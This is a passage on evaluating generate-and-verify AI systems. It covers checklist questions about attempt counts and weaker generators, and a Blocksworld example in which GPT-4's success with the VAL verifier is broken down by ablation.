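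3. **How many attempts did it take?** The number means little until someone compares it with what blind guessing or an older model would need. Eight thousand tries are few for a Python program and more than enough to guess an AIME answer.
4. **What happens with a weaker generator?** If the score barely changes, the search and the verifier were doing most of the work. If it falls to zero, as it did with the Pythia models on CodeContests, no verifier could have made up for the generator.

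Credit for a system's success can't always be divided neatly between the model and the verifier. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 with VAL solved 82% of the problems. Without VAL, it solved about 34%, a loss of 48 points. With VAL but with misleading names, which handicap the generator and leave the verifier untouched, it solved about 10%, a loss of 72 points. These are rough comparisons between separate experiments, but the two losses add up to 120 points, well over the 82 the full system scored. Each part contributes much more when the other is present, so it is better to report both losses than to argue over what percentage of the success belongs to the model.
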